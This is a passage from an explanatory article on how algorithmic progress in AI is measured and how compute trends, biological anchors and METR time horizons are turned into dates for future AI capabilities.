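| 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.61× | 0.37× |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.5× | 2.4× |
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 3.2× | 10× |

The last factor in the third row would be 2.5 instead of 2.4 if it were calculated from the new method's budget. The difference between the two conventions grows as the difference between the exponents grows, so anyone quoting a large gain should say which method's budget it refers to.

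A difference of 0.01 between the two methods' exponents is easy to miss in small runs, because it changes the ratio of their excess losses by less than 5% over a hundredfold range of compute.

### Where the factor of 22,000 came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular innovations. They began with ablations, undoing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

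The gains were small. Normalizing the network's internal numbers before each block, rather than after it, gave a gain of a factor of 1.87. Replacing a simple optimizer with AdamW gave 1.67, a newer way of encoding token positions gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them overstated the total. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM, the recurrent type of network that transformers replaced, the gain was 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the combined gain was 1.33 and the product was 3.55. The researchers suggest that putting one older part back into a modern system does extra damage because the other parts don't fit it.

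The figures of 7.9 and 1.33 come from fitted curves. Individual training runs gave 5.9 and 2.7 instead, and by that measure the four newer changes overlap much less.

Estimates from other papers for better data (a factor of 3), better tokenizers (1.6) and mixture-of-experts models (2) bring the small-scale total to about 76. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same web text. With the loss floor set at 1.9, the compute exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute budget multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

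The projected gain is about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated only 7.2, using a model in which the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale.

The second change that depends on scale is the move from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for splitting compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. The gain grows because the older rule's split gets further from the best one as the compute budget rises. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 1.0 at $10^{19}$ FLOP, 1.8 at $10^{21}$, 7 at $10^{23}$ and 46 at $10^{25}$. These figures depend on the published Chinchilla constants, which later refits did not support, and on the assumption that developers followed the older rule.

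They projected all the gains to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan split | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% | Assumed not to |
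| Total | 3,360× | 100% | |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The shares are on a log scale because the factors multiply.

The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times the reconstructed total, but the true gap is probably larger. Gundlach and colleagues date the figure to 2012–2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014–2023. An 8-month halving time over the full 11 years gives about 93,000, which is 28 times the reconstructed total.

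### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs stayed below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the projection to 2023 extends their curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute.

Over that distance, the result is very sensitive to the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, or about 0.0065. With the curves still matching the measured losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the coefficients fixed instead, so that the curves no longer passed through the data, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case.

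The small models also differ from large ones in ways that could affect the slopes. The smallest models have a width of 32 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so almost all their parameters are in the embedding table. All the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which may understate the transformer's advantage, since transformers make better use of long contexts. But few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might raise the LSTM exponent and shrink the gap.

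Even the gains in the "everything else" row may depend on scale. The transformer without the newer changes had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues treat this difference as negligible, but if it is real, the gain from those changes would nearly double between $10^{16}$ FLOP and the 2023 budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at $10^{20}$, whereas the reconstruction uses a constant factor of 2.

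Better training data is the main rival explanation, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test it. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the measured gain. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tried to separate the effects of data and model changes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They compared the model changes between GPT-2 and the much newer OLMo-2 with the change from a 2019 web dataset to a heavily filtered 2025 one. The data change had the larger effect, but they call it naive to conclude that model improvements hardly mattered from 2019 to 2024.

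Epoch AI thinks data and scale both contribute a lot to gains in efficiency. It doubts that better algorithms alone explain them, because a gain of 10 times per year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs are not very different.

### A recent method whose gain grows with scale

The LSTM comparison concerns an architecture that few developers still use for language models. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) looked for changes that would improve the exponent of a current transformer.

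Their best method starts training with a shallower network. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, it copies the middle layers, adds the copies to the network, and trains them separately from then on. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first and can't yet use all the depth it will need later. The method also uses a "boundary operator", which normalizes the network's internal numbers between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group.

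The researchers tuned each design separately and compared it with a standard transformer:

| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper transformer | 1.08× | 1.08× |
| Boundary operator | 1.12× | 1.25× |
| Boundary operator and more depth | 1.19× | 1.34× |
| Boundary operator, more depth and growth during training | 1.30× | 1.55× |

Extra depth alone gives a constant gain, while the other gains grow with compute. On a second dataset, the full method's gain was 1.6 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and the fitted curves project a gain of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ FLOP. That increase requires an exponent only about 5% larger than the standard transformer's.

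Chen and colleagues checked the extrapolation by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. The curves imply a gain of 1.8 at that budget.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for the exponent. With the Chinchilla constants, gains of 1.6 and 1.8 at that budget differ by only about 0.01 in loss, which is smaller than the forecast error. The comparison also depends on the standard transformer's extrapolated curve, and an error common to both curves, such as a wrong loss floor, could have produced the same miss. The projection to $10^{25}$ FLOP then extends to about 8,000 times more compute.

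Tuning matters as much here as it did in the dispute over the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents. When the researchers used the standard transformer's settings for the boundary-operator design, its exponent advantage disappeared. A developer who tests new methods with old settings could discard one that would have helped at full scale.

### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

More recent estimates of the yearly gain are mostly higher than the 2024 one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score is

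$$Q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\theta-d)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $s$ is its steepness. Models that took different tests become comparable as long as enough other models link the tests together. One can then ask how quickly the compute needed for a given $\theta$ falls. The assumption that a single number captures a model's capability is a simplification. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

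*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with less training compute than any before them. For each level, it fits a line through those models' compute over time. The median slope corresponds to a gain of 16 times per year, while a weighted mean of the slopes, with weights chosen by judgment, gives about 60.

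| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Gain over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, relative to an LSTM, as budgets grow | 2.1× | 41× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed texts, 2012–2023 | 3× | 243× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 7,800× |
| MIRI, median | Least compute for each capability level, 2023–2025 | 16× | 1 million× |
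| MIRI, weighted mean | The same | 60× | 780 million× |

The final column shows how much a five-year projection depends on a rate that researchers can't estimate precisely. Nobody proposes extending the last two rates that far. Epoch AI lists a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 estimate and 2 to 50 for the main 2025 one. MIRI expects 20 for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. These ranges overlap heavily.

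Part of the disagreement is about definitions. MIRI measures *catch-up* progress, which is how much less compute it takes over time to match a capability that some model already has. A small developer can do this partly by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. This counts as a gain of 30 times or more, but it would not help a developer build a model better than any existing one.

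Fitting lines to a few models can also produce absurd rates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Annualizing that gives an efficiency gain of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million times per year. Erdil and Besiroglu also showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that choosing an easy or a hard performance threshold could change an earlier estimate of the rate by about a factor of ten.

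The statistical models also usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

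Similar estimates aren't necessarily evidence for each other either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three rates of 3 to 4 times per year. One is based on the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on falling prices among open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

### The same model measured against different references

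If efficiency gains depend on scale, their yearly growth rate also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute but no new inventions. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% per year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The gain for Chen and colleagues' 7.4-billion-parameter model also depends on the comparison model and the measure. It needed about 1.8 times less compute than a standard transformer with the same loss. The projected gain over the standard transformer was 2.5 to 3.5 times when measured by scores on a set of tests instead. The model matched the estimated test score of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model while using about 19 times less compute, but that figure also reflects newer data and several years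 of other improvements.

A calculation has to use the same reference algorithm throughout. Measured in LSTM units, a transformer's effective compute grows as $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. Putting this into the LSTM's scaling law correctly makes excess loss fall as $C^{-0.093}$. Putting it into the transformer's law makes excess loss fall as $C^{-0.129}$, because this counts the transformer's better exponent twice. After a thousandfold rise in compute, this mistake overstates compute about 15-fold.

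### What slower compute growth would do

If part of the gain from better algorithms came from larger compute budgets, algorithmic progress will slow when compute growth slows. Forecasters often assume instead that it will continue at its old rate.

Forethought estimates the size of this effect from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it did historically, the projected gain was 21,400 by 2025. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it was only 155. On a log scale, about half of the gain disappears. (This is less than the 88% for the scale-dependent changes because the transformer was already much better than the LSTM at $10^{18}$ FLOP.)

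Suppose that physical compute has been growing 4 times per year and the algorithmic gain 3 times per year, so that effective compute grows 12 times. The table gives the growth in effective compute over the next five years, depending on how much of the algorithmic gain, on a log scale, came from larger budgets:

| Compute growth from now on | None of the gain | Half of the gain | All of the gain |
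|---|---|---|---|
| 4× per year | 249,000× | 249,000× | 249,000× |
| 2× per year | 7,800× | 2,000× | 500× |
| No growth | 243× | 16× | 1× |

As long as compute keeps growing at its past rate, the three assumptions give identical forecasts, so all three can fit past data equally well. Their forecasts differ only if that rate changes.

The bottom row matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one that would set the limit at $10^{24}$ FLOP. The proposal also recommends restricting algorithmic research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If half of that fall depends on larger runs, a cap alone slows progress considerably more, which weakens the case for restricting research.

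A limit on money or electricity is not quite the same as a limit on operations. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates *logical compute*, the work that the scaling law refers to, from the physical resources that deliver it:

$$\text{energy used} = \frac{\text{logical compute}}{\text{efficiency}}$$

Logical compute can grow even when the electricity supply is constant, as long as efficiency improves. Efficiency here is the product of improvements in chips, number formats, model architecture and the software that runs them. In Lu's model, with an exponent of 0.063 and efficiency doubling every 16 months, ten years of constant energy use would cut excess loss by about 31%, compared with 14% without efficiency gains.

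Forecasters could also count mixture-of-experts designs twice. Lu treats them as a way to deliver logical compute more efficiently, while Gundlach and colleagues count them as an algorithmic gain, so a forecaster who takes a hardware-and-systems trend from one source and an algorithmic trend from the other could include the same improvement in both. Lu's 16-month figure comes from a study of how quickly the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell, which is a compute-equivalent gain, not a measure of operations per unit of energy.

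A slowdown in compute growth would reduce some gains less than the table suggests. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but became harmful at large ones, so slower compute growth would preserve such gains for longer.

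The effect on new discoveries is harder to predict. A method with a better exponent may look no better than the old one in small tests, so researchers with limited compute could overlook it. But if each level of compute makes a different set of methods worthwhile, as Forethought suggests, today's largest budgets may allow improvements that nobody has found yet. Progress at a fixed budget could then be faster than the past rate implies.

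## From compute forecasts to dates for future capabilities

To turn growth in effective compute into a date, a forecaster has to estimate how much of it a capability will need and when a developer will be able to buy that much. The amount a developer can buy in a given year is a product:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending on the run} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{compute-equivalent gain}$$

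The forecast date is the year in which this product passes the threshold. If the three factors grow by constant multiples $s$, $h$ and $a$ each year, and the threshold is $R$ times today's effective compute, then

$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln(s\,h\,a)}$$

Suppose that a capability requires $R$ times today's effective compute, where $R$ is a trillion. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is 12 years. A threshold ten times higher adds one year. Fivefold annual growth instead of tenfold adds about five years, and it would add about ten if $R$ were $10^{24}$. Errors in growth rates therefore matter more for distant capabilities than for near ones.

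### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She combined four estimates:

- **Training requirement:** the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms. She gave a probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude.
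- **Algorithmic progress:** the requirement halves every two to three years, up to a total improvement of between one and five orders of magnitude.
- **Hardware price:** compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.
- **Spending:** the most expensive run costs about \$1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles roughly every two years until it approaches 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Most of the work went into the training requirement. Using median values, the main calculation goes roughly like this:

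1. The human brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Cotra allowed ten times as much for a model built with 2020 methods.
2. A model running at that rate would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters.
3. A scaling law relating parameters to data, extended from much smaller models, gives about $10^{13}$ training examples.
4. Each example takes $10^{16}$ FLOP for every second the model has to act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra called this period the effective horizon. (It is a property of training and differs from the time horizon that METR measures.)

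Multiplying these gives about $10^{29}$ FLOP times the effective horizon in seconds, while her full distribution was centered on $10^{30}$. Since nobody knew the right horizon, or whether the brain was the right comparison, she assigned weights to several possibilities:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much compute as a brain uses while growing up | 5% |
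| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the genome has bytes of information | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all animal brains used during evolution | 10% |
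| None of these | | 10% |

The median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

The third step is a scaling-law extrapolation that has not held up well. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, published two years later, would give $6 \times 10^{15}$ examples if one example counts as one token. That is 600 times the extrapolated number, which would delay the date by about five years if effective compute grows 3.6 times per year. But a reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Chinchilla, that a far smaller model trained on more data might match a brain. The reader reasoned that brains may be much larger than is compute-optimal because an animal can't easily get more data, which would require a longer life or faster neurons.

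### Which estimate missed

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with later data from Epoch AI. It finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, although she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her large error was on algorithmic progress. She expected it to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, but the measured figure was about 200%, a tripling. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 per year, instead of the 3.6 she forecast.

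The wait formula can separate the two errors. Astral Codex Ten describes the whole distance as about twelve orders of magnitude. With constant growth rates, covering it takes:

| Growth rates | Physical compute per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8× | 1.3× | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3× | 13 |
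| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3× | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes about nine years, and correcting physical compute alone removes about four. (All the dates are earlier than Cotra's own because growth slows down in her model.)

A halving time of 30 months, the middle of Cotra's range, gives four halvings in ten years, a gain of 16 times. The 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 gives 15 halvings, a gain of about 33,000 times. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about 2,000 after a decade, although neither rate looks extreme.

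Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found a halving time of 16 months. She lengthened it because researchers optimize directly for such benchmarks, but nobody could yet optimize for training a transformative model. A halving time of 16 months would have given a 181-fold gain over ten years. On a log scale, about a third of the gap between the 16-fold and 33,000-fold gains therefore comes from her adjustment and two-thirds from the study. Astral Codex Ten attributes the study's low rate to its easy target, on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

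Her cap on algorithmic progress, which ranged from one to five orders of magnitude, was another hidden constant. At an 8-month halving time, progress would reach the low end in just over two years and the high end in about 11.

Cotra said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component. The blogger Nostalgebraist had pointed this out at the time, arguing that a complicated model can depend on one or two poorly researched numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the model used single values for the halving times instead of distributions. That made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to the early dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

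Algorithmic progress doesn't explain the whole change in the date, however. Astral Codex Ten says that with Epoch's numbers, a later version of the model predicts AGI in 2030. That version is Tom Davidson's, which he described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), and it adds the feedback from AI that helps with AI research. The recalculation is John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), and it changed the threshold as well as the growth rates:

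| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's figure of about 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035. He lowered the threshold from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. To get this number, he assumed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and kept Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He calls this the more debatable of his two changes. So only about half of the shift comes from measured growth rates, and the rest depends on a judgment about what current systems can do. (He also puts the model's original growth rate at 2.5 times per year, lower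 than the 3.6 that Astral Codex Ten gives for Cotra and Davidson.)

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put numbers from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model, and the median inputs gave a date of about 2090, later than Cotra's own. The difference arose mostly because the forecasters expected spending to grow more slowly and hardware prices to fall more slowly. The same model has therefore produced dates decades apart, using inputs that informed people considered reasonable.

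The model may also have omitted a source of progress. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer when they answer, which a forecast of training compute leaves out. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times more than the one before. A commenter replied that the extra reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute. Astral Codex Ten also says the rate of progress changed around 2024, but by too little to explain the forecast's error.

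### From a loss to a date

Cotra based her threshold on biology, whereas The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, derives one from a language-model scaling law. It estimates how much compute a model would need before a judge could no longer tell its work from a human expert's.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely the expert and the model are to write each token. On text by the expert, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the expert rises by an average of $\delta$ per token, where $\delta$ is the model's loss minus the entropy of the expert's text. If the floor of the scaling law equals that entropy, $\delta$ is the excess loss. To reach odds of 100 to 1, for example, the judge needs $\ln(100)/\delta$, or about $4.6/\delta$ tokens. If a human judge needs $m$ times as many, the model can pass as an expert over a text of $K$ tokens as long as

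$$\delta < \frac{4.6\,m}{K}$$

The scaling law then gives the compute at which the excess loss falls that low. Epoch AI based $K$ on the length of a scientific paper because it expected automated science to be transformative. Its 80% interval for $K$ was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI calls $m$ the slowdown factor and gives it a median of 53.

With $K$ at 21,000 and $m$ at 53, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.012. Under the published Chinchilla constants, that takes about $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. The Chinchilla exponent is so small that the answer depends on roughly the 6.5th power of $K/m$:

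| Change in the input | Change in the compute required |
|---|---|
| Slowdown factor twice as large | 91 times less |
| Slowdown factor 290 instead of 9.8 (85th and 15th percentiles) | 4 billion times less |
| $K$ 222,000 instead of 2,000 | 20 trillion times more |

The slowdown factor is the weakest of these inputs. Epoch AI took it from a poll of its own staff and calls it perhaps the most subjective parameter, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's writing. $K$ has an even larger effect, but it corresponds to something a forecaster can choose and describe. An apparent error in the coefficients matters much less than either. Epoch AI lists $A$ as 306, where Hoffmann and colleagues published 406.4, and using the lower value would reduce the compute required by a factor of about 2.3.

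The method also works only if the floor equals the entropy of human text, and small runs can't establish that. Suppose models can only get within 0.05 of the entropy. However much compute had gone into the model, a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 could then identify it after about 4,900 tokens, fewer than the 5,600 or so in an average paper. Estimates of the Chinchilla floor alone differ by about 0.2.

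Epoch AI describes the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moved the whole distribution towards $10^{25}$ FLOP, cutting each value's distance from that point on a log scale to five-sevenths. A requirement of $10^{32}$ FLOP becomes $10^{30}$, which brings the date forward by about two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

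To get dates, Epoch AI combined this distribution with estimates for spending, hardware and algorithms. Like Cotra, it started from progress on image classifiers and assumed that transformative models would improve more slowly. The median date was 2029, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI warns that these dates come from extrapolating trends and don't represent its overall view.

### Extending the measured capability instead

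A forecaster can avoid most of these estimates by plotting a capability against time and extending the line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides the most widely used data for this. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve for each model relating its success rate to that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%.

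If the current horizon is $H_0$, the target is $H$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. The doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the full series since 2019. A working month of 167 hours is about five doublings away:

| Target horizon | Doublings from 320 minutes | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 196 days |
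|---|---|---|---|
| One work-week (40 hours) | 2.9 | 0.7 years | 1.6 years |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.0 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.1 | 2.5 years | 5.4 years |

Using the slower trend instead of the faster one more than doubles the forecast wait for any capability. Measurement errors usually matter less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which takes one month on the faster trend. If older models' horizons stay the same, the trend since 2024 also becomes slightly less steep, and the two effects together delay the forecast date for a one-month horizon by about seven weeks.

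Measurement has become harder since then. In May METR said that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That limit is three times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, and on the faster trend horizons triple in under five months. In June METR gave three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reflecting different measurement choices, and said the figures were not robust. The trend is therefore hardest to check at the long horizons that interest forecasters most.

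A horizon also applies only to the kind of task measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that models can complete some very large software projects when a program can easily check the result. A single horizon for all software work would not show this. The paper also reports that the 50% horizon doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025 and then jumped in early 2026, though the measurement behind the jump was unreliable.

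Even forecasters who know the data well have underestimated this trend. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how far software capabilities would advance that year. By March, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that those forecasts already looked much too conservative.

### What the trend leaves out

A line through past horizons assumes that whatever drove them will keep growing at the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what happens if compute does not. Their model has two parts:

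1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute.
2. Better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments also take compute. After a short adjustment, the algorithmic gain grows at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute.

If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's compute, both sources of progress slow together. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, the horizon is therefore a power of effective compute, so its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

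For example, if horizons double every 7 months and compute growth then falls by half, each later doubling takes 14 months. A milestone 12 doublings beyond the slowdown would arrive seven years late.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter to begin with and more of its doublings fall in the slow period.

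They tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the algorithms stay nearly the same while compute varies. Tenfold more training compute raised the horizon by a factor of about 2.8. A single slope fitted both families reasonably well over four orders of magnitude, but most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the curve flattened somewhat at the top. Allowing for the flattening increased the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven. Forecasts are usually this sensitive to a slight bend near the edge of the data.

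Leaving human researchers out of the model makes less difference. If they were included and their number kept growing at the old rate, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A larger risk to the forecast is that AI systems start doing the research. The model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more compute, so its forecast would no longer apply if one began.

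The January 2026 data also weaken one of its premises. If the doubling time fell from 196 to 89 days without a matching rise in compute growth, horizon growth is not simply proportional to compute growth. On the faster trend, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability before 2028, so the expected slowdown would come too late to delay that milestone. But if algorithmic gains depend on scale, that would be another reason to expect slower progress when compute growth slows.

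### Choosing the threshold

Even with a good trend, a forecaster has to decide what horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. It defines this arrival as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had reduced the 80% time horizon he thought this would require from three years to one year because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

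A threefold cut in the threshold is about 1.6 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimated doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of his total change. Most of the rest came from shortening his estimate of the doubling time, which had been 5.5 months. The two revisions weren't independent, because Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the new models in the trend data and also led him to lower the threshold.

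Nobody can determine such a threshold from the horizon data. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI shouldn't need a horizon of years, because people can divide most projects into shorter tasks, and many employees leave before a long project ends. But dividing a project well may take long experience with it, and tests on separate tasks don't measure that skill.

The project's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), acknowledges the problem. It says that the required horizon is unclear, and that perhaps no finite one would be enough. It now combines the horizon method with two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (An uplift of one means no help at all, so subtracting it serves the same purpose as subtracting the floor from a loss.)

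Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess over one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the project's full model | 25 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic staff surveys | 15 |
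| Uplift today of 4, from an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Uplift today of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 |

For uplift, the threshold matters less than the starting point, which is almost the reverse of the problem with time horizons. Developers can measure uplift today, but the existing measurements disagree widely. Survey answers may be inflated, while METR thought its own study's estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

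Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and all three feed into the same model of effective compute. The update says that its authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been biased towards their existing views.

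A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised the same suspicion about Cotra's forecast, suggesting that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. A reply pointed out that she had almost no other data on algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter answered that she still had room to adjust, because her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040, made about five changes to the model rather than simply raising that rate. Neither side can prove its case. But if forecasters do adjust inputs towards an expected answer, the errors in those inputs are no longer independent, and a close match between methods is weak evidence that they are accurate.

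### Long arguments and steady trends

Forecasts like Cotra's depend on many uncertain numbers, which both critics and supporters see as a weakness. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called hers the most informative forecast he had found, but considered it less reliable because of its many uncertain assumptions.

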